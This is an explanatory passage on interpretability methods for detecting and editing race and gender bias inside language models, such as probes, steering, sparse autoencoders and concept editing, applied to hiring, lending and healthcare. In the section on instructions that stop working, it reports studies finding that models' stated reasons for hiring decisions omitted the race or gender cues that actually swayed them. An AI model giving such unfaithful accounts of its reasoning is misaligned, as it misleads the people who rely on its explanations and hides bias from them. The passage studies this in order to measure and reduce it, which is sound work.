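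Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which the same probe has to learn random labels. In the screener's case, the auditor could randomly label each first name "red" or "blue". Nothing in the model corresponds to these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising names. Suppose the probe scored 95% on gender. If it also scored 90% on colours, most of its success on gender could come from memorising names too. If it scored only 55% on colours, the activations would almost certainly group names by gender. The auditor can also test the probe on names left out of its training data.

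Low probe accuracy is weak evidence that the information is absent. The erasure tests showed that another kind of classifier may still find it. Researchers may also have probed the wrong layer or token. For example, the model might store gender at the name's token and move it to a later token only when predicting a pronoun.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses gender in its recommendations. The screener writes summaries with sentences such as "She led the audit", so it has to keep track of gender to get the pronouns right. A probe would find gender information in the model even if its recommendations were fair.

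A model's internal representations can also contradict its answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that read both images and text, using pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. The models encoded florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, but some or most of them answered "male" when they had to choose. No model encoded a worker as male and then answered "female". The pattern already existed in the base models, and training them to follow instructions amplified it.

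Finding little group information doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, either. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 models with and without alignment, the further training meant to make a model helpful and safe. Alignment cut agreement with openly racist associations from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the researchers asked the models to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", without mentioning race, alignment raised the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%. Inside a smaller aligned model, the activations for "black" were closer to the word's colour meaning than to its racial one. The researchers suggest that this is why the safeguards against racism weren't triggered.

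Some of that 91.4% may have little to do with race. The figure was 93.6% when the prompt made clear that the words were colours, but only 38.5%, below an even split of 50%, when the researchers used racially distinctive names. Résumés contain names, so the last figure is the most relevant to hiring. The study still shows that a model can produce a troubling answer even when it fails to represent a group.

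### Tracing an effect through the model

To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced a way to do this for gender bias. They argued that a probe may find information that is in the model by coincidence, and that a test of outputs doesn't show which parts of the model produced them.

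Causal mediation analysis comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then affects the illness indirectly, through the aspirin, and directly, through everything else. In a language model, a changed input word plays the role of the drug, and a component such as an attention head plays the role of the aspirin.

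Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Writing *y* for the ratio and *z* for the component under study, they define three effects:

$$\text{total}=\frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1,\qquad \text{direct}=\frac{y_{\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1,\qquad \text{indirect}=\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1$$

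The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the direct effect, the researchers give the model "man" but hold the component at the values it had for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they give the model "nurse" but set the component to the values it had for "man". If this change raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.42 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.42/0.14 − 1, or 2. The researchers average each effect over many sentences.

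A total effect above zero doesn't by itself show that a model is biased. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1. Changing "nurse" to "man" could still raise the ratio to 13.1, for a total effect of about 12. The measure is more useful for comparing models or components than for judging whether any one is fair.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentence openings such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Ending this one with "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and found that, in the small version of GPT-2, intervening on ten heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. When they tested neurons with the nurse and man sentences, intervening on 4% of them was enough to match the full effect. A version with random weights showed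 almost no effect, so the bias came from training.

Those ten heads can match the total effect even though other heads also matter, because some of the others increase the effect and many reduce it. The match therefore doesn't show that the bias is confined to the ten heads or that disabling them would remove it. Neurons also work in combination, so testing them one by one can miss nearly all of their effect. In the same model, the indirect effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

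Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, applied the same logic to hiring. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, short profiles with a name, a degree, years of experience and a number of referrals. LLaMA hired applicants with Asian names over 25 percentage points more often than applicants with White names. They then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions in the model's activations that encodes race. They took the activations for one applicant and replaced the part in this subspace with the corresponding part from another applicant. If the subspace encodes race, the model should then decide as if the first applicant had the second one's name.

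Swapping the subspace produced the same decision as changing the name 74–85% of the time. Doing nothing would often match too, because changing a name often leaves a yes-or-no decision unchanged, but the swap outperformed the baselines that Nguyen and Tan tried. The subspaces that worked best were large, covering 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. They didn't reliably work with a differently worded prompt, so an auditor should use the employer's exact prompt when looking for race or gender in the model.

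### When part of a layer does more than the whole

Swapping activations within a subspace can create an effect that the model never produces by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but the recommendation depends on it. A woman's activations are (1, 0) and a man's are (−1, 0), so gender has no effect on the recommendation.

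Now suppose a researcher swaps only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The woman's activations change from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second neuron is now −1, a value it never has for a real applicant, so the recommendation changes. Swapping both neurons completely would give (−1, 0) and leave the recommendation unchanged, so the partial swap only appears to show where the model uses gender.

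This suggests checking the swap against one that replaces the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from Makelov and colleagues in which changing one direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while replacing all the activations at that point gave −8%. An effect that vanishes when the model receives all its natural activations is probably not part of how it normally works. Other researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful, but an auditor who wants to know how real applicants fare should give them little weight.

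### Fair decisions, biased internals

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations at a strength the researcher chooses. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England used steering to test whether a model that treats Black and White mortgage applicants equally still contains information that could make it discriminate.

They created 1,500 matched pairs of loan applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one. Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer model from Google, had to answer A for approve or B for deny. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs. The model approved the application with the White name in 12 of these and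 the one with the Black name in 10. Its confidence in its decisions hardly differed either.

Tripathy and Buckmann then measured the average difference between the two versions inside the model. At each layer *l*, they took the last token's activations for the Black name, *h*<sub>B</sub>, subtracted those for the White name, *h*<sub>W</sub>, and averaged over all *N* pairs:

$$\mu^{l}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{l}_{i,B}-h^{l}_{i,W}\right)$$

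This difference-of-means vector is a group direction, like "she" minus "he" in a word embedding. Its length grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal, then suppresses it in the last layer.

The vector's length grew roughly in proportion to the activations. It was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where its length began to rise, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Much of the increase may therefore just reflect larger activations overall. The final drop may also come from rescaling, since the software library used in the study normally returns the last layer's activations after a step that rescales all of them.

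To test whether the vector matters for decisions, they added it back at strength *α*, with *d* set to +1 to push towards the Black names and −1 to push towards the White names:

$$\tilde{h}^{l}=h^{l}+d\,\alpha\,\mu^{l}$$

They steered the model on a random sample of 100 pairs. Before steering, it approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names.

| Applicants' names | Original decision | Steered towards | Result |
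|---|---|---|---|
| White | Approved | Black names | Nearly all reversed at layers 18–24, at strength 40 |
| Black | Approved | White names | Few reversed |
| White | Denied | Black names | Few reversed |
| Black | Denied | White names | Few reversed |

The near-complete reversals therefore concern 32 applications. The second row shows that not every direction turns an approval into a denial, even with a strong push. The last row is harder to explain if the model simply treats "more White" as "more creditworthy", because the steering should then have gotten some of the denied applicants approved. But some of them may have had credit too poor for any push along this direction to help.

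Steering in the later layers had little effect, although the vector is longest there. To test whether the late vectors still carried a usable signal, Tripathy and Buckmann added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at strength 10, which they take as proof that the late signal is relevant to decisions and not accumulated noise. The result shows that the late vector can affect the decision, but not that it is more potent than the layer 24 vector, because it is also much longer and so changes the activations more at the same strength.

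The placebo tests have a similar weakness. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs in which both names were White or both were Black. The resulting vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer decisions, so not just any two sets of names would produce the same result. But a shorter vector applied at the same strength is also a smaller intervention, and they don't report scaling the placebo vectors to the length of the racial one. Doing so would show whether the vector's direction matters or only its length.

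The asymmetry ran the other way in Qwen2.5-14B. That model also treated the two groups equally, but steering mostly reversed its decisions on applicants with Black names, and worked in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the output incoherent before it produced reliable reversals. The results suggest that each model has its own hidden pattern, which equal approval rates wouldn't reveal. They don't support a general claim that models that seem fair have a hidden bias against Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that fairly small changes could disrupt the equal treatment.

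### What very strong steering shows

Strength 1 is the average change in the activations at each layer when a White name is replaced with a Black one, so strength 40 is forty times that change. Replacing the name changed the decision in only 22 of the 1,500 matched pairs.

At strength 40, a steering vector that is 1% as long as the activations becomes 40% as long. By a rough calculation, adding it at right angles to the activations gives a result with a cosine similarity of about 0.93 to the original. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports another experiment on Gemma 3, in which 95% of the natural activations at a given position had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with each other. By that standard, strength 5 (a cosine of 0.999) would be within the normal range and strength 40 far outside it. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different tasks.

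Interventions often push a model's internal representations outside their normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this with three popular kinds of intervention, including one based on mean differences. They distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Pernicious departures can produce the result the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason.

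Moving activations in a straight line can also distort a model's predictions at moderate strengths, because natural activations may lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's estimate of an average from 300 towards 700. When the estimate reached 500, the predictions had become much too spread out. Steering along the curve of natural activations kept their normal spread. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also steers along the curve.

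The mortgage result is therefore good evidence that the later layers of Gemma-3 can turn this direction into a denial, but not that they do so for real applicants. A real application might contain stronger signals of race than a name, such as a college or a church. Researchers could test this directly, without changing the activations, by comparing matched pairs of applications that differ in several such cues.

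Researchers can also calibrate steering against ordinary text. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave the model OLMo-7B hospital notes about patients with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. They removed the gendered words, then copied in activations from "The patient is Female" or "The patient is Male" at double strength. They did the same for race. They then compared the results with what happened when the prompt stated the patient's gender or race.

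| Difference in patients rated at risk | Copied activations | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus White patients | 8.3 points | 4.3 points |

For gender, the edit had almost exactly the same effect as ordinary text. For race, its effect was about twice as large as that of ordinary text, although that estimate varied a lot between prompts. In another task, the model wrote descriptions of patients with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis. Copying the "male" activations at normal strength did not change the patient's gender, but doubling them changed it every time. The researchers used a second model to check that the text remained fluent. An auditor of the invented screener could look for the strength at which steering has the same effect as a résumé that states the applicant's gender, and distrust results that appear only at much higher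 strengths.

The study also suggests that gender is easier to locate than race. Copying activations at a single middle layer was enough to change a patient's gender, but changing race worked better when the researchers copied activations at several layers at once. The activations for the word "prostate" also encoded maleness. When the researchers copied them, at five times their normal size, into sentences about nurses and secretaries, the model switched from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases.

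### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference vectors can only find concepts a researcher chooses to look for, while sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody specified in advance. The autoencoders address superposition, a problem in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in the activations *h* and rebuilds them from a large set of learned directions *d*, called features:

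$$h \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_W d_W$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, and each *z* measures how active a feature is. *W* is often many times the number of neurons, but training forces nearly all the *z* values to be zero for any one token. Because so few features are active at once, each one may have a single readable meaning. People or another language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

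Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, tried this on a model simple enough to check against its training text, which was 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës. They trained an autoencoder for each of the model's eight layers. Features for gender and family were among the most stable, but most features were poor detectors. The researchers scored how well each feature ranked prompts containing its concept above other prompts, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The average score in each layer was only 0.22 to 0.27, though a few features scored above 0.55.

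In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge notes through two Gemma 2 models and looked for the features that best predicted whether the patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature already had a label about African Americans. This feature was more active for a random Black patient than for a random White patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, where chance is 50%.

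The same feature was active on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. A probe for race would have produced an accuracy score without showing these associations. A hiring equivalent might be a feature for women that is also active on "part-time" or "assistant".

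Labels can mislead, however. One feature had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital notes it mostly responded to mentions of replacement heart valves. Ahsan and Wallace therefore wrote new labels from clinical text, and an auditor would need to do the same with résumés.

They also steered the models with the race feature and asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger, though none of the models' written explanations mentioned race. Features for White patients had almost no effect on the smaller model and raised the share by 9 points in the larger. These estimates are probably high, because the researchers chose the steering strength partly based on how many "yes" answers it produced.

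On more realistic tasks, such as deciding from a note whether a patient might have a given condition, the race features mattered little. Stating that the patient was Black instead of White shifted the gap between a model's "yes" and "no" scores by 0.15 to 0.51, while removing any one race feature changed it by about 0.07 at most. The models responded to race mostly through something other than the features with racial labels.

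Tripathy and Buckmann found no race features in the mortgage model, although they searched four layers with autoencoders of about 16,000 features each. They suggest that race may be spread over many features or that a larger autoencoder might be needed. The inputs could also explain the difference from the healthcare study. A discharge note can run to hundreds of words about a patient's illnesses and circumstances, while a mortgage application offered only a name. Ahsan and Wallace also recorded each feature's highest activity anywhere in the note, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann took their other measurements at the last token, where a feature that responds to names may no longer be active.

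Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that change from one training run to the next and concepts that split across several features. An auditor who finds no gender feature in the screener therefore can't conclude that the screener ignores gender. The auditor could first run résumés that state the applicant's gender. If no feature responds even to those, the autoencoder is not sensitive enough, and the lack of a feature that responds to names is not evidence that the screener ignores the gender they suggest.

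## Changing a model's internal representations to reduce bias

Once an auditor has found a race or gender direction inside a model, a developer can edit the activations so that the direction has less effect on decisions. An easier option is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares both methods on hiring decisions. The instructions worked with short, artificial prompts but failed with more realistic ones, while the edit removed most of the bias in every setting tested.

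### Instructions that stop working

The study used 111 real résumés from IT workers, with the names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Seven models decided whether to interview each candidate. Three were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and four had downloadable weights (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B).

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The first was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the second was not to favour or penalise disadvantaged groups. The third was to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement on equal opportunity.

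With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for every model, averaged over the four instructions. When the researchers added Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt, all seven models favoured Black candidates, by 2 to 12 points. Gender gaps were mostly smaller and favoured women.

No instruction was best for every model. Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under the second instruction and 13 to 15 under the others. Gemini's gap was 11 points under the second instruction, about twice as large as under the first or third. An employer that chose an instruction by testing one model could therefore increase the gap by switching to another. Every run included an instruction, so the experiment shows that bias remained despite the instructions but doesn't measure how much they reduced it.

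Asking the commercial models to give brief reasons before answering reduced the racial gap to between 0 and 4 points. It rose to between 5 and 8 when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in these tests.)

The written reasons didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns had reversed its decision. For example, the model accepted an IT specialist with a military background named Tamika Williams, describing the government experience as transferable, but rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would probably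 find it reasonable.

Removing the diversity language from Meta's culture statement hardly changed the gaps, so that language does not seem to be the main cause. Alignment training may be a more general explanation. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. Models with alignment training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. These advantages were about five times as large as in the same models before alignment training.

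In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with the same résumés. They asked seven models to explain their decisions and looked for influences that the explanations mostly left out. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations, usually by 3 to 5 points. However, the explanations did not always omit race. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related cue in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

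Other tests found little or no bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. In the matched-pair tests by Gao and colleagues, ten of the twelve models released since 2024 favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Those prompts named the employer but didn't describe its culture or how selective it was, so GPT-5.4-mini could still be biased with a real employer's prompt.

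### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks edited the four downloadable models with affine concept editing (ACE). ACE measures how far each activation vector lies along a group direction and moves the vector along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. For gender, the first step is to run texts about women and men through the model and average each group's activations at each layer, giving *h̄*<sub>w</sub> and *h̄*<sub>m</sub>.

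The second step subtracts one average from the other, as in the difference-of-means vector used for mortgage decisions. ACE as used here also divides each number in the result by *σ*, the amount by which that number normally varies, so that a few very variable numbers don't dominate. (A tiny constant, *ε*, prevents division by zero.) It then rescales the result to length 1:

$$d=\frac{\bar h_w-\bar h_m}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad u=\frac{d}{|d|}$$

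The third step finds the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

$$b=\frac{\bar h_w\cdot u+\bar h_m\cdot u}{2}$$

The last step happens while the model reads a résumé. At every token and in every layer, ACE shifts the activation vector *h* along *u* until its projection equals *b*:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u$$

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and their average activations are (7, 5) for women and (1, 1) for men. The difference is (6, 4). If the first number normally varies by 2 and the second by 1, dividing each difference by its normal variation gives (3, 4), which rescales to *u* = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1.

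| | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|
| Activations before the edit | (7, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Projection on *u* | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Shift needed to reach the midpoint, 4.8 | −3.4 | +3.4 |
| Activations after the edit | (4.96, 2.28) | (3.04, 3.72) |

Hard debiasing instead sets both projections to zero, which is lower than either group's average. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks found that this worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. The midpoint is closer to values the model normally handles.

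After the edit, the two averages have the same projection on *u* but are still different vectors. Without the division by *σ*, both would have become (4, 3). The researchers divided by *σ* because it did less damage to Gemma-3's general ability. But according to the proof behind LEACE, a linear classifier can still detect gender whenever the groups' averages differ. The edit can therefore make decisions fairer without erasing gender from the model, so matched pairs are a better test of its success than a probe.

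### Smaller gaps, with some damage

The directions came from short texts that a language model wrote about invented decisions, rather than from the résumés. This made the test harder, because an earlier attempt to edit race inside a model had worked poorly when the prompt changed. The table gives results for the prompts with Meta's details. A positive gap favours Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, often used to measure a model's general ability.

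| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit also worked for a selective job at General Motors, where average racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.8 points fell below 1. The researchers report that the remaining gaps across all their tests were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5.

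Those limits apply to averages over the four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With the third instruction, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 points before the edit to 5.4 after it. With the fourth, a gap of 0.5 points in favour of women became one of 3.2 points in favour of men. Each figure comes from 222 pairs, so 5.4 points is a difference of 12 decisions, and some of the variation is probably chance. Still, an employer uses one prompt, so it needs to test the edit with that prompt.

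Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both. The edit made the model fairer, but it also made it more lenient, which is harder to explain as a correction of bias. If the edit had the same effect on the invented screener, about 2,700 more of the 20,000 applicants would advance.

One possible reason is that the race or gender direction overlaps with something the model uses to judge quality. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found a direction for expertise, and steering models along it changed how many candidates they hired. If an edit for race also moves activations along such a direction, the model could judge all candidates as more or less qualified. With a simple prompt, where there was little bias to correct, the edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points, so the effect also depends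 on the context.

In the study's most useful test for employers, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured candidates from the other two colleges by 2.1 and 1.0 points respectively.

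Colleges also differ in prestige, so the original gaps alone don't show that the models had inferred race. The edit is better evidence because its race direction came from texts unrelated to these colleges. If prestige had caused the gaps, removing that direction should have had much less effect.

Neither the prompts nor the résumés fully matched real hiring. The prompts said a lot about company culture but almost nothing about the job's duties and requirements. The open models accepted 42% to 79% of candidates, even when told to accept only about the top 10%. The researchers also acknowledge, in the discussion of their post *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, that they didn't compare the edit with fine-tuning (training the model further on suitable examples). They measured yes-or-no decisions, so the invented employer would have to check whether the edited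 screener still wrote accurate summaries and used the right pronouns.

### Removing features one by one

ACE moves activations along a single direction per attribute, without requiring anyone to know what else that direction contains. Sparse autoencoders allow a more selective approach, in which a person reads the features and decides which to remove. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, SHIFT. It ranks features by their effect on a classifier's answers, has a person judge which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero. The classifier can then be retrained on what remains.

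"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests SHIFT on online biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so a classifier could predict profession from gender alone. On test data where gender and profession were unrelated, its accuracy was 63%. After SHIFT and retraining, accuracy rose to 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

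This success may show only that the task was easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies gave 93.7% accuracy without an autoencoder, using a classifier that read the model's first layer. At the fourth layer, which SHIFT used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, which was worse than SHIFT. But someone who only wants a fair classifier can use the first layer instead. SHIFT's remaining advantage is that it may reveal a cue that nobody thought to delete, such as softball on a résumé.

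Ahsan and Wallace first tried removing race features in medicine on a simple task, asking Gemma 2 models to invent patients with a given condition. They compared removing the feature for Black patients with telling the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Black patients, unedited | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
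| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The results changed when the models had to assess real hospital notes or decide whether to give pain medication. Removing all the race features, seven in one model and nine in the other, made no difference in three of five tests and slightly reduced the racial gap in two. Removing them in five layers at once was no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but in the cocaine test it overcorrected and made the model more likely to flag White patients.

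This is the reverse of the hiring result, where instructions failed and editing worked. But the two edits are very different. ACE changes every layer along a direction calculated from whole groups of texts, while removing features changes only the parts of the activations that someone has labelled as race. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts, so removing the labelled features misses much of it.

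Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, combine the two approaches. Their method selects the autoencoder features whose activity differs most between groups, combines their input weights into one direction, and removes that direction from the original embedding. The autoencoder helps find the direction but doesn't have to rebuild the embedding, a step that usually loses information.

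In tests on photographs of celebrities, the method reduced the difference between the gender mix of search results and that of the whole collection by 69%. However, the score for classifying hair colour in the group with the lowest score fell from 0.75 to 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A gentler version kept that score at 0.75 and reduced the difference by 30%. The method might also work on text, but these results are only for image embeddings. The method needs a new autoencoder for each model, and the gentler version handles only attributes with two values.

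### Side effects of steering features

Developers can also turn features up or down instead of removing them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early trial on Claude 3 Sonnet, using 29 features related to social bias and politics. Steering at strengths from −5 to 5 did little damage to general ability, but stronger steering quickly reduced it. (These strengths use a different scale from the ones in the mortgage study.)

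The features' labels did not reliably predict the effects of steering. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The label described what activates the feature, which doesn't show whether turning it up would make the model's answers fairer. By contrast, turning up features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in the test. At strength 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%.

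In a brief test on political questions, Anthropic also found that instructions and feature steering had similar effects, both intended and unintended. Claude 3 Sonnet is now an old model, but later work with other kinds of steering has found some of the same problems.

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used one question-answering test to tune steering vectors for eight kinds of bias. Scores on that test improved by 12.8% on average, but scores on StereoSet, another stereotype test, improved by only 1%. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering reduced stereotyped answers in models that had not been fine-tuned. In fine-tuned models, which include nearly all chatbots, it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. A bias score can therefore improve because the model gives fewer unrelated answers, even if it is no less likely to prefer the stereotype.

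Steering reduced sexist answers less than a simple instruction did in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026). Five models received questions about gender along with an instruction to answer in a sexist way. They gave sexist answers 57.9% of the time without any correction, 50.9% with steering and 30.2% with an additional instruction to be fair. Editing the weights reduced the rate to 24.3%. This doesn't contradict the hiring result, because resisting an openly sexist request is a different problem from ignoring a name on a résumé. But an employer can't assume that an internal edit will reduce bias more than a well-written instruction.

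### Access, other groups and relevant information

All these edits require access to the model's activations or weights, so an employer that rents a commercial model can usually change only the prompt and the input, as *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out. The employer could switch to a model it can run itself or ask the provider to make the edit. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but edited only the four downloadable models, so there is no direct evidence of how well ACE would work on the commercial ones.

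The edit covers only the groups its designers chose. The models Wang and colleagues tested selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, and alignment training made this penalty about two and a half times as large. An edit for race and gender wouldn't target that penalty. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also found that correcting one bias can worsen others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training three models to be fairer about gender made their answers to ambiguous questions more biased about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

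Separate edits for race and gender may not work equally well for every combination of the two. ACE calculates both shifts from the original activations and subtracts them together. If the race and gender directions overlap, the gender shift also moves the activations along the race direction. If the cosine between the directions were 0.2, a gender shift of 3.4 (the size in the invented example) would leave the race projection off target by 0.68. The error would be in opposite directions for women and men, so the edited model could still treat Black women and Black men differently. Karvonen and Marks report the race and gender gaps separately, which could hide such a difference.

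Separate edits for race and gender could cover most cases if the two biases simply add up. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they do, since they found no significant extra effect for combinations such as being both Black and female. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore, found that résumés suggesting Chinese or White men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women. The models picked up ethnicity mainly from languages and gender from hobbies. This doesn't prove that the combination had an extra effect, but it shows that the pattern found with American names can reverse elsewhere. An edit built from Black and White American names may not help these applicants.

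Removing group information can be wrong in hiring, as it can in medicine. Treating disabled applicants fairly can mean adjusting the job or selection process, so a model without information about disability may count a career break for medical treatment as a lack of commitment.

Sometimes the job determines whether a cue is relevant. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description didn't ask for any language. The same preference would be reasonable for a job serving Spanish-speaking customers. An edit that removed ethnicity might also weaken the model's ability to recognise Spanish as a skill, so the employer would need to test the edited model both on jobs that require Spanish and on jobs that don't.

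## Measuring bias over a large body of outputs

A developer who has changed a model's prompt, training data or activations can't tell from a few outputs whether the model has become fairer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers on different runs. In one OpenAI test, a partly trained version of GPT-4o mini was asked "What is 44:4". It gave a user named Melissa an answer about adults and infants, and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Both answers were wrong. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) warn in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that one or two responses can't support any conclusion, even when the difference looks like a stereotype, as it does here.

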